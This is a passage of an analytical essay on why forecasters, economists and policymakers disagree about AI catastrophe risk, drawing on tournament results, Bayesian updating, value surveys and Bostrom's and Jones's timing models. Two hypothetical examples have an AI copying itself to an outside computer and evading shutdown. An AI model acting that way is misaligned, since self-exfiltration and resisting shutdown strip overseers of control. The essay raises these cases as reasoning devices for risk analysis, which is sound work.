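The groups also had different assumptions about the world. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so humanity is unlikely to die out within a lifetime. The concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. They also put more trust in arguments with many theoretical steps. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 most careful thinkers would accept a theoretical solution to the problem of aligning AI with human goals. Such a solution would cut the concerned group's median risk estimate from 25% to 2% but leave the sceptics' median unchanged.

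Karger thinks the evidence suggests that people disagree about AI risk more because of their long-run expectations and general worldviews than because of misunderstanding or their short-run expectations. He was saddest that short-run expectations didn't explain more of the disagreement, because time could resolve differences over the next few years soonest.

### Who has been right so far?

Each side could still defer to whoever has the better record. In September 2025 the institute checked the forecasts on the 38 tournament questions that had known answers by then. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened.

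| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

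Most of the sceptics in the 2023 study were superforecasters, so these four results give the concerned some support. They count against the view that AI will be slow to become powerful. But all four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, so they are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be. Fast progress is also weak evidence about whether AI will want to harm people or whether society will stop it, and the groups disagreed about both.

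Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

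Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views of long-run risk. The most accurate quarter weren't reliably more or less worried about 2100 than the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates to believe. A good record on next year's questions is a reason to trust someone's forecasts for the year after, but it doesn't yet show whether Ada or Ben is right about the end of the century.

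More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If one group clearly outperformed the other over eight years, that would be better evidence than the record to date, although 2100 would still be seventy years away.

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of experts who make repeated forecasts about AI. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, a reader describes a correction to the institute's report, which had presented a figure of 23% as a plain probability. The corrected wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will say, by 2030, that AI most closely matches a scenario of rapid progress. Because this is a forecast of what experts will say, two leaders could both accept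 it and still disagree about whether rapid progress is coming.

### Why the same evidence can leave people apart

A mathematical result proved by Robert Aumann makes this disagreement look puzzling. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, he showed that rational people cannot disagree about a probability if they have the same priors and update by Bayes' rule, and if their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. Priors are the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence, and Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability.

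The idea is that an estimate is itself evidence. If Ben knows that Ada is rational and started with the same beliefs he did, her 20% must reflect evidence he hasn't seen. He should raise his own estimate, and she should lower hers for the same reason. They keep adjusting until they agree, even if neither tells the other what the evidence was.

The participants in the 2023 study knew a good deal about one another's estimates and reasons but still disagreed, so at least one of Aumann's conditions must have failed. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. People who start from the extinction of the mammoth probably don't share a prior with people who start from the slow pace of history. They may also doubt each other's judgement. One sceptic wrote that safety researchers "seem to think very differently to me"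 when explaining why a change of mind among them might not matter. Leaders, in addition, may not state their estimates honestly.

Different priors can affect how people read evidence as well as where they start. Suppose a laboratory reports that its newest AI tried to copy itself to an outside computer and that the staff caught it in time. Ada thinks such a report is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Ben is struck that the safeguards worked, and thinks the report is only half as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Their likelihood ratios are 3 and 0.5.

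Under Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds of catastrophe by their own likelihood ratio. Ada's odds triple from 0.25 to 0.75, which raises her probability from 20% to 43%. Ben's odds halve from about 0.0101 to about 0.005, which lowers his probability from 1% to 0.5%. Although both fully believe the same report and make no arithmetic mistakes, the gap between them grows from 19 percentage points to more than 42. A second such report would take Ada to 69% and Ben to 0.25%.

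Polarisation occurs when the same evidence drives people in opposite directions. Something close to it happened even within the concerned group. Participants were asked how they would respond if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. One added ten points to their estimate of the risk because dangerous AI would arrive sooner. Another would worry a bit less, because it would be reassuring that evaluators were good enough to discover this by 2030.

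Participants more often expected to move in the same direction, which is called parallel updating. If Ben also used a likelihood ratio of 3, he would go from 1% to 2.9% while Ada went to 43%. The ratio between their odds would still be about 25 to 1, but the gap in percentage points would double to 40. If the report reassured them both, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5, Ada would fall to 11% and Ben to 0.5%, and the gap would shrink to less than 11 points. So a smaller gap may only mean that the evidence was reassuring, while the underlying disagreement has not changed.

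Economic growth is a harder case because participants disagreed about what it would mean for AI risk. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in any year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Within the concerned group, six would worry less and five would worry more. A trusted growth forecast could therefore bring Ada's and Ben's decision thresholds closer together while moving their risk estimates further apart.

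People usually learn how to read evidence by seeing what follows it. Two sailors who disagree about what a falling barometer means will find out who is right within a few weeks, because storms are common. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, and nobody would be left able to learn from it. But forecasters could repeatedly test some smaller steps in the argument, such as whether bad behaviour in laboratory tests predicts bad behaviour in ordinary use. They could also ask Ada and Ben to write down their likelihood ratios before either sees the laboratory's report.

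## How much of the dispute comes from different values?

Even if Ada and Ben agreed on every forecast and on how to read every new report, they might still want different things. But Milton Friedman claimed in 1953 that when disinterested citizens disagree about economic policy, it is usually because they predict different consequences, not because their basic values differ. If the same is true of AI, people who fund forecasting tools are working on the main cause of the disputes.

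Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, tested the claim on their fellow economists. In the summer of 1996 they sent questionnaires to specialists at 40 leading American research universities. They received replies from 65 labour economists (a 39% response rate) and 69 public economists, who study taxes and government spending (66%).

Each economist marked how strongly they favoured or opposed six or seven policies, such as a higher minimum wage. They also estimated relevant quantities, such as how much teenage employment would change if the minimum wage rose by 10%. Four more questions covered values, including whether policy should give more weight to equality or to efficiency.

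### What economists disagree about

At least three-quarters of the economists took the same side on only one of the 13 policy proposals, a higher petrol tax. Their values predicted their policy opinions much better than their estimates did. Among labour economists, the typical correlation with a policy opinion was 0.53 for a value and 0.18 for an estimate, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among public economists, the figures were 0.35 and 0.13.

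The table shows how much of the variation in opinion the economists' answers could account for statistically.

| Proposal | Estimates alone | Values alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 2.5% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| End a federal affirmative action programme | 19.7% | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| Expand tax-free retirement saving | 17.8% | 18.6% | 31.3% |
| Pay for schools from state instead of local funds | 23.7% | 11.0% | 26.6% |

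Fuchs and colleagues compared how well economists' values and their factual estimates explained their views on 13 policy proposals. Values explained more for nine of them. For example, economists who expected a higher minimum wage to destroy more teenage jobs were not reliably less willing to raise it. Estimates explained more than values on school funding, where economists who thought state funding would improve test scores tended to support it. Together, values and estimates explained on average only 38% of the variation in labour economists' views and 27% in public economists' views.

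Facts didn't matter even though people disagreed about them. On a typical question in the labour survey, 41% of the economists gave a 95% confidence range that excluded the group's average estimate.

The labour economists agreed about how much unions raise wages, probably because H. Gregg Lewis had spent many years reconciling the research. The middle half of their estimates fell between 10% and 15%. Yet when they rated their support for a law that would make unions easier to form, on a scale from 0 to 100, the middle half of the ratings ranged from 24 to 65. A large effect on wages can be an argument against unions, because it distorts the labour market, or for them, because it moves money to workers.

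An earlier survey of 50 health economists by Fuchs also found much more agreement on facts than on policy. Together these results are fairly strong evidence against Friedman's "usually", at least among specialists, but there are reasons to discount them a little. The table compares estimates with a score that combines four answers about values, and combining answers removes some of the noise, which favours values in the comparison. The correlations don't have this problem because they use one value question at a time. One of the value questions asked whether the federal government should redistribute more income, which is almost a policy question itself. Economists may also have understood the technical questions differently from one another, which would hide some of the influence of facts.

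### Values in the disputes over AI

Several differences in values could divide people over AI even if they shared every forecast.

One difference in values is how much future generations count. In 2003, Nick Bostrom argued that even a very long delay in technological progress could be worthwhile if it made an existential catastrophe less likely, because so many future lives depend on humanity's survival. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist, and mostly finds that long delays would be a mistake.

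People who care only about those alive today may still disagree about how to weigh faster cures against safety. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might prevent most of those deaths. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it, because they think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Their disagreement with Bostrom may therefore be mostly about facts.

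A global ban would also need enforcement, and Bostrom worries that the necessary controls could push the world towards totalitarianism. Someone who values liberty less, or trusts governments more, would be more willing to accept that risk.

National loyalty also contributes to the dispute. A leader who cared equally about everyone's safety might share Amodei's fear of authoritarian states building powerful AI first, but a nationalist would also want to stay ahead of friendly democracies.

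Some people care more about harm that is happening now than about a possible catastrophe later. Bostrom mentions employment laws that make it harder to lay off workers, which would probably slow AI progress slightly. A politician might support such a law to protect jobs this year and give little thought to its effect on the risk of extinction.

### Counting only the people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper shows how much the choice of whose interests to count can matter. He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching then increases life expectancy if

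(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. The decision threshold from Ada and Ben's example gives the same answer. Success would add 1,360 years and failure would take away 40, so the threshold is 1,360/1,400.

The 97% threshold depends heavily on a medical forecast. It would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, and 67% if it also made life twice as good.

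Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ for the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), p₀ for the risk of launching today, and r for the rate at which research reduces that risk. The best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g).

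People should wait to launch until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, this is 18.6%. At that point, another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during that year who would have survived an immediate launch. The best wait is therefore about eight months if the initial risk is 20%, and more than nine years if it is 50%.

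Further assumptions can lengthen or shorten the eight-month wait. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the best wait rises to 2.6 years, because the extra centuries of life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, they should launch at once. If each additional year of life is worth a little less than the one before, which is one way to allow for risk aversion, they should wait 1.1 years.

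Bostrom also expects safety research to go much faster once researchers have the system to study. In one of his scenarios, developers need five years to build it, and research removes 5% of the risk each year during that time. Once the system exists, the yearly rate rises to 70% for about four months, then falls to 25% for a year and slows further after that. With an initial risk of 20%, the best pause before deployment is about nine months. If developers could skip the five years, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years.

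The last version of the model adds safety tests for a leader who doesn't know how dangerous the system is. In the same scenario, the tests lead her to launch almost two years later on average, and the average risk at launch falls from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, they lead her to launch about two years sooner, and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. Both results are better for people who want long, good lives for themselves. But someone who mainly wants humanity to survive would regret the second result, even though it came from better information.

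### Two leaders with the same forecasts

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, considers both humanity's survival and that of individuals. When the goal is humanity's survival, the reason to hurry is that some other disaster might destroy humanity during the wait. Ordinary deaths don't end humanity, so they are no reason to hurry. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but found that selfish actors should accept an even higher risk.

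A calculation made for this report compares two leaders who agree that launching today would carry a 20% risk and that other disasters have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year (an invented figure). The first leader wants to maximise the life expectancy of people alive today and follows Bostrom's first formula for waiting. The second wants only to maximise humanity's chance of survival, so she should wait until the risk from AI has fallen to h/(h + r), where h is the yearly risk from other disasters and r is the proportional rate at which the AI risk falls each year.

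| Risk removed by research each year | Wait if only people alive today count | Wait if only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 79 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7.1 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |

If safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, two leaders who agree on every fact in the model want to launch 28 years apart, and neither would learn anything from another forecast of the risk. If it removes 90% each year, they are less than a year and a half apart and could probably compromise. Leaders who know that their values differ may therefore gain more from a good forecast of how fast safety research can go than from another estimate of p(doom).

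Both leaders are extreme cases. Most people care to some extent about both the living and future generations, and the weight they give each would determine where they fall between the two columns.

### Replies to Bostrom

Many readers objected to counting only existing people. In the discussion under an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one compared it to wanting to live and not minding killing others to do so. The reader added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

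Bostrom replied that he doesn't think this view is correct and wouldn't endorse it overall, but considers it part of a more plausible view and worth studying separately. Another reader defended it as close to what most people care about, namely themselves, their families and their friends.

Another objection is that even people who care only about the living want more than long and healthy lives. They want their children to be happy, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because the old would wait for their grandchildren's sake and the young would hurry for their grandparents' sake. This seems doubtful, because parents commonly make large sacrifices for their children, and it is far from obvious that children would do as much in return.

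The average also doesn't show who lives and who dies. Bostrom notes that x can be the expected share of people killed as well as the chance that everyone dies. Judged by life expectancy alone, a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity would then be worthwhile, because the remaining 4% would live for 1,400 years and bring the average to 56 years. Hardly anyone would accept that. Some of Bostrom's later models value additional years less, and he discusses giving priority to the worst off, but the simple 97% figure reflects neither consideration.

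At least part of Häggström's disagreement with Bostrom could be about the size of the risk and how much a delay would reduce it, rather than about values. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström condemns the case for accelerating AI in moral terms, as "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But he also writes, at 58, that the race to superintelligence threatens his own chances of reaching 65. Someone who believes this has a good reason to oppose the race even if he counts only people alive today.

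Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. A badly designed pause could drive research underground or into the military, and a temporary ban could become permanent. The likelihood of these outcomes is a factual question that forecasts could help answer.

### Values that depend on facts

Like Häggström's, the economists' stated values might partly reflect their factual beliefs, a possibility Fuchs and colleagues discuss. Someone may say she places little value on equality when she really means that redistribution does too much damage to the economy. Views about redistribution could also rest on beliefs about its effects on crime or family life, which the survey didn't cover.

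Fuchs and colleagues doubted that this explained their results, but they couldn't think of a test to rule it out. The economists' estimates leaned slightly towards their values, more often than chance would produce. Either their beliefs had shaped their values or the reverse.

The survey also included a small experiment in which half of the labour economists received the technical questions before the policy questions. Thinking about the facts first made them less likely to support higher welfare payments, even after allowing for their views on redistribution. It had no significant effect on their average answers to the other policy questions. This suggests that reminding experts of what they already believe rarely changes their opinions, though new evidence might do more.

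Interests can also look like values. If launching carries a 20% risk and research removes a tenth of it each year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait four years. Someone with ten years left should want to launch immediately, at any risk up to 48%. Both want a long life, but the older person has less time to wait for it. Bostrom adds that some people might want to hurry for profit, glory or influence. A company head with such motives could talk sincerely about curing the sick, but might not change his plans if a forecast showed that the cures would come later than he hoped.

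Leaders can be wrong about other people's values as well. In a study Bostrom cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to go on living. A politician who claims to know how much risk old people would accept for a cure could make a similar mistake, which a survey would correct better than a forecast.

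To find out how much of the dispute over AI comes from different values, researchers could combine an economists' survey with an experiment. They could give some leaders, chosen at random, a new forecast, such as how many jobs AI will eliminate by 2030, and then ask all the leaders what they expect and which policies they support. If the forecast changed expectations but not policies, values might be the reason. But the new figure might also not have crossed the point at which people would support a different policy. The researchers would therefore need to test several forecasts, from reassuring to alarming, and see at what point, if any, each person changed their mind.

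## How much comes from different appetites for risk?

Leaders who want the same future may still respond differently to the same forecast, because one of them is more willing to gamble. Suppose a woman is offered a coin toss that would either halve her income for life or multiply it. If every doubling of income is worth the same to her, she should take the bet whenever winning would more than double her income. But if extra money loses its value faster than that, she may refuse however large the prize, because no gain could help her as much as losing half her income would hurt her.

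Economists describe such attitudes with a utility function, u(c), which measures how good life is for someone who consumes an amount c each year. The value of a little extra consumption is u′(c), or marginal utility, and u″(c) is the rate at which that value changes as people grow richer. The standard measure of risk aversion is the curvature of the function:

γ = −c × u″(c) / u′(c)

If γ is the same at every level of consumption, utility has the form

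u(c) = ū + ln c, when γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), when γ is any other number

Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. The woman who accepts any prize that more than doubles her income has a γ of 1. With a γ of 2, she would refuse every prize.

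### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones, an economist at Stanford, used these formulas in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) to work out how long a society should run an AI that makes people richer but might kill them all. *American Economic Review: Insights* published a version of the paper in 2024.

In his main example, the AI raises consumption by 10% for each year of use (g) and carries a 1% yearly risk of human extinction (δ). Society chooses the number of years, T. To keep things simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. Society therefore maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of the survivors:

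e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Another year of AI is worthwhile while the extra consumption is worth more than the risk to everyone's lives. Society should stop when the two are equal:

δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets it at 6 for Americans today, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 to them and they consume about $40,000 a year. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. People value their lives more as they grow richer, so society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

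If γ is 1, the value of a year of life rises one-for-one with the natural logarithm of consumption. The value has to rise by four, from 6 to 10, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years and brings a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and brings a 4% chance of extinction.

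The two societies agree about growth, danger and the present value of a year of life, but one would run the AI almost nine times as long as the other. This gap varies greatly with the risk. The rows for 1% and 2% in the table are Jones's, and the others apply his formula to different risks.

| Extinction risk per year | Years of AI if γ = 1 | Total risk | Years of AI if γ = 2 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
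| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

If both societies learned that the yearly risk was 2% instead of 1%, they would agree to stop at once. If they learned that it was 0.5%, the gap between them would grow from about 36 years to 129. An alarming forecast could settle a dispute that comes entirely from different attitudes to risk, while a reassuring one could make it worse. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", so the example doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

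γ may not even measure appetite for risk. Someone with a γ of 2 may have nothing against gambling but think that being 55 times richer wouldn't make life much better. That is closer to a difference in values, and research on how much wealth improves people's lives might change her mind. Jones's formula leaves out the possibility that someone dislikes gambles as such and gives a bad outcome more weight than its probability warrants.

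People with the same γ can also make different choices because some are poorer. Jones notes that the poor have more to gain from growth and should be more willing to gamble. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would run the AI for more than five years at a 2% yearly risk, while the average American wouldn't start. The president of a poor country could therefore want faster progress than the president of a rich one, even if both were equally averse to risk.

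### If AI also makes people live longer

In Jones's second model, society decides once whether to adopt the AI and faces all the danger immediately, which avoids the invented yearly risks. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year, and people may live for 200 years. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that society should accept.

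| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The 4.9% is almost exactly Ada's threshold of 5%, so she could have a γ of 2 and expect AI to bring growth but no medical progress. If she came to expect 200-year lives, she would accept more risk than Ben, whose threshold is 25%.

Longer lives matter so much because extra years don't lose their value as extra money does. For someone with a γ of 2, even immediate infinite wealth would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Longer lives also narrow the gap between the risks that cautious and bold people accept. A society with a γ near 1 accepts seven times as much risk as one with a γ of 2 if AI brings only growth, but about twice as much if AI also doubles life expectancy. Forecasts of medical progress might therefore reduce disputes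 that seem to come from different appetites for risk.

The same forecasts also affect how much risk people who care a lot about future generations would accept. In the version with infinite wealth and a γ of 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if life expectancy stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if life expectancy doubles, because all the later generations would live longer too.

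Many people would find 91% absurd. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, which could lead to more cautious limits. He also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer, which is central to Bostrom's calculations.

### Unknown odds

Jones assumes that societies know the odds, but real leaders have to guess them. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns that each hold 100 balls. One has 50 red and 50 black, and the other has red and black in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to draw from the urn with known contents when a red ball wins a prize, and also when a black ball does. No estimate of the other urn's contents can explain both choices, because if it has fewer than 50 red balls, it must have more than 50 black ones.

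Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. A leader with a γ of 1 would run Jones's AI for 40 years if she knew that the risk was 1% a year. If she thought the risk could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, she might plan for the worst case and stop immediately. Others would probably take her for a pessimist. But a slowdown has unknown odds too, since nobody knows what rivals would do in the meantime. Another leader with the same dislike might continue for that reason.

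A trusted forecast should help most where the forecaster has proved well calibrated on hundreds of similar events, because her next 10% forecast is then almost as reliable as the odds of a draw from an urn with known contents. Forecasters could build such a record on cyberattacks or laboratory accidents, but not on human extinction. A 10% chance of extinction by 2100 may therefore be the best available guess and still feel like a bet on an urn with unknown contents.

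Some sceptics distrust the figures altogether. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers claim no special knowledge of AI, argues that people should examine the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind "seemingly precise" claims about risk. A more accurate p(doom) would probably not impress them, but they might be interested in forecasts about particular steps, such as how often AI agents will break into outside databases.

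For a leader who plans for the worst case, evidence that rules it out can be more useful than a better central estimate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows this with a government that promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1% a month and to delay AI by no more than 12 months, so that a rival can't overtake it.

In Gan's scenario, the final AI would be 57 times too dangerous without more safety research. A laboratory that did only safety research would need at least 17.2 months to make it safe enough. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so with the permitted delay the laboratory has 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's main estimate, those 17.2 months of work would take more than 30 months, and the government couldn't keep both promises.

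If the government can be sure only that research meets the minimum productivity Gan's proposed policy needs, keeping the promises means customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If it knows that research is as productive as the main estimate, the loss falls to 4.1%. Better evidence therefore reduces the loss from caution, which may persuade people who are less averse to risk. The figures rest on the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, because nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

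### Who has to prove what?

People also disagree about who should have to produce more evidence when the existing evidence is inconclusive. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants companies to demonstrate that a powerful AI is safe before they release it. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, would generally wait for a problem to take shape before regulating. They debated the question in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

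Tegmark compared AI to nuclear power, where he said a company must show that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years before it can start building. Ball replied that regulators ask aircraft makers for specific facts about a plane's parts, not for proof that it won't crash. He doubted that anyone could list the equivalent facts for something as general as AI. He also expected industries threatened by AI to use a powerful regulator to keep it out.

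Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, according to a summary by Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in September 2025. But he opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. In the interview, published by 80,000 Hours, he said that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules can lock society into a bad course. For example, an AI that learns on the job might just have a longer memory or might constantly rewrite itself, and he thinks governments would need to handle these cases quite differently.

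He also wants to be more confident before supporting a law than before making a private decision, because a law imposes his guess on everyone else. He makes exceptions for well-understood threats and for measures that would help in almost any future, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections.

Suppose Tegmark and Ball both accepted a 10% chance that the next generation of AI would cause a disaster without new rules. Tegmark could say that the companies had failed to show their product was safe, and Ball could say that 10% was too uncertain a basis for a law. As with Ada and Ben, a better forecast would settle their dispute only if it fell outside the range between their thresholds.

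Ball and Tegmark both worry about mistakes that nobody can undo. When Ball said that companies would be liable for the harm they caused, Tegmark asked whom they would pay if everyone was extinct, and Ball conceded that liability is no help in that case. Ball worries that a bad law would last. Forecasters could test part of that concern by using the history of earlier technology laws to estimate how likely legislators are to amend a given AI law within five years. Wiblin argued in the interview that early rules would give governments time to learn from their errors, while a government that waited might act too late.

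A government can also estimate what a disaster might cost before one happens. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the American government has for years made insurers put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Someone like Ball, who wants well-defined problems, might find such estimates more useful than a single probability of doom.

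However, Ball's case is partly about the facts. He told Tegmark that he places a lower probability on the dangers. In his 2026 essay *2023*, he writes that his main disagreement with "doomers" is probably over whether a single AI system could transform the world so quickly that people could not influence what followed.

New evidence has also changed Ball's views. About a month after the last amendments to SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before it answered, and Ball saw how quickly such models would improve. This was one of his reasons for supporting a milder bill, SB 53, the following year. After Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at hacking for general release, Ball wrote in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that laissez-faire was unlikely to work, though he still opposed a licensing system.

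Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball* reported that Dean Ball was due to start leading a policy team at OpenAI in July 2026, giving him an employer with a stake in the outcome. In a lecture that October, he still preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation because he thought bans could drive dangerous work underground, according to a hostile account in The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*.

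### What a choice reveals

Ball has explained his reasons at length, but observers often have only a leader's decision to go on, and leaders with different beliefs about the risk can make the same decision. In Jones's first model, someone with a γ of 2 who believes the risk is 1% a year would stop the AI after 4.5 years, and so would someone with a γ of 1 who believes it is 1.55%. The beliefs of two leaders who both run the AI for 40 years could differ by a factor of 38, if one has a γ of 1 and puts the yearly risk at 1% while the other has a γ of 2 and puts it at only 0.026%.

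Given a forecast of 1%, the first leader would carry on as before, while the second would want to stop after 4.5 years. People who know only that both leaders favour AI can't tell which of them would change course because of the forecast.

Many people who build AI think the risk is substantial. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. His colleague Samuel Marks said that senior employees tend to be the most worried. Two months later, while Meta was developing advanced AI, its head of AI, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity might lose control of superintelligence, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported.

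They may not all have a large appetite for risk. Someone may work at an AI company because he thinks he can make its products safer. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, said that even worried developers are afraid to slow down because their competitors might not. These developers may consider the risk far too high but see no safer choice.

Asking leaders for both their estimate of the risk and their decision threshold would help if they answered honestly. But a company head who estimated the risk at 10% and put his threshold at 30% would be admitting that he was prepared to take a one-in-ten chance with everyone's lives. Giving a low estimate would be much easier, and he might even come to believe it.

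Setting a limit in advance would make it harder for governments to avoid saying how much risk they accept. The AI Futures Project suggests that outside assessors should hold each company to a maximum existential risk, for example 1% a month, which adds up to about 11% over a year. Arguments over whether a company had exceeded the limit would then be about the facts, though a government could still choose assessors known for low estimates.

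## Do shared forecasts help when each side gains by racing?

Two leaders can share a forecast, want similar things and accept the same risks, yet fail to make a deal that would leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states go to war when such a deal exists, and much of his answer also applies to a race to build advanced AI.

In one of Fearon's examples, two countries have $100 to divide. If they can't agree on a split, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon considers three things that could stop them from agreeing on one: they may have secrets and a reason to lie about them, nothing may make them keep their promises, or the prize may be impossible to divide.

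### What a public forecast can fix

If both countries are certain they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can give them both that much. If both trusted a forecast that gave each an even chance, a deal would be possible again. The funders' assumption fits this case best, because the whole quarrel comes from a mistake about the facts.

Fearon gives three reasons why both sides might be too confident: emotions such as national pride, evidence so complicated that their analysts interpret it differently, and military secrets. Forecasting tools are best suited to the second problem. Fearon calls that explanation entirely plausible, but he sets it aside because he wants to explain wars between perfectly rational leaders.

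Forecasters can do less about secrets. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it claimed to be stronger, and Japan couldn't explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. A government with a secret AI system could be in the same position. Forecasters who saw only public evidence might assess the system more accurately than the rival's analysts, but they could still miss whatever the government had hidden.

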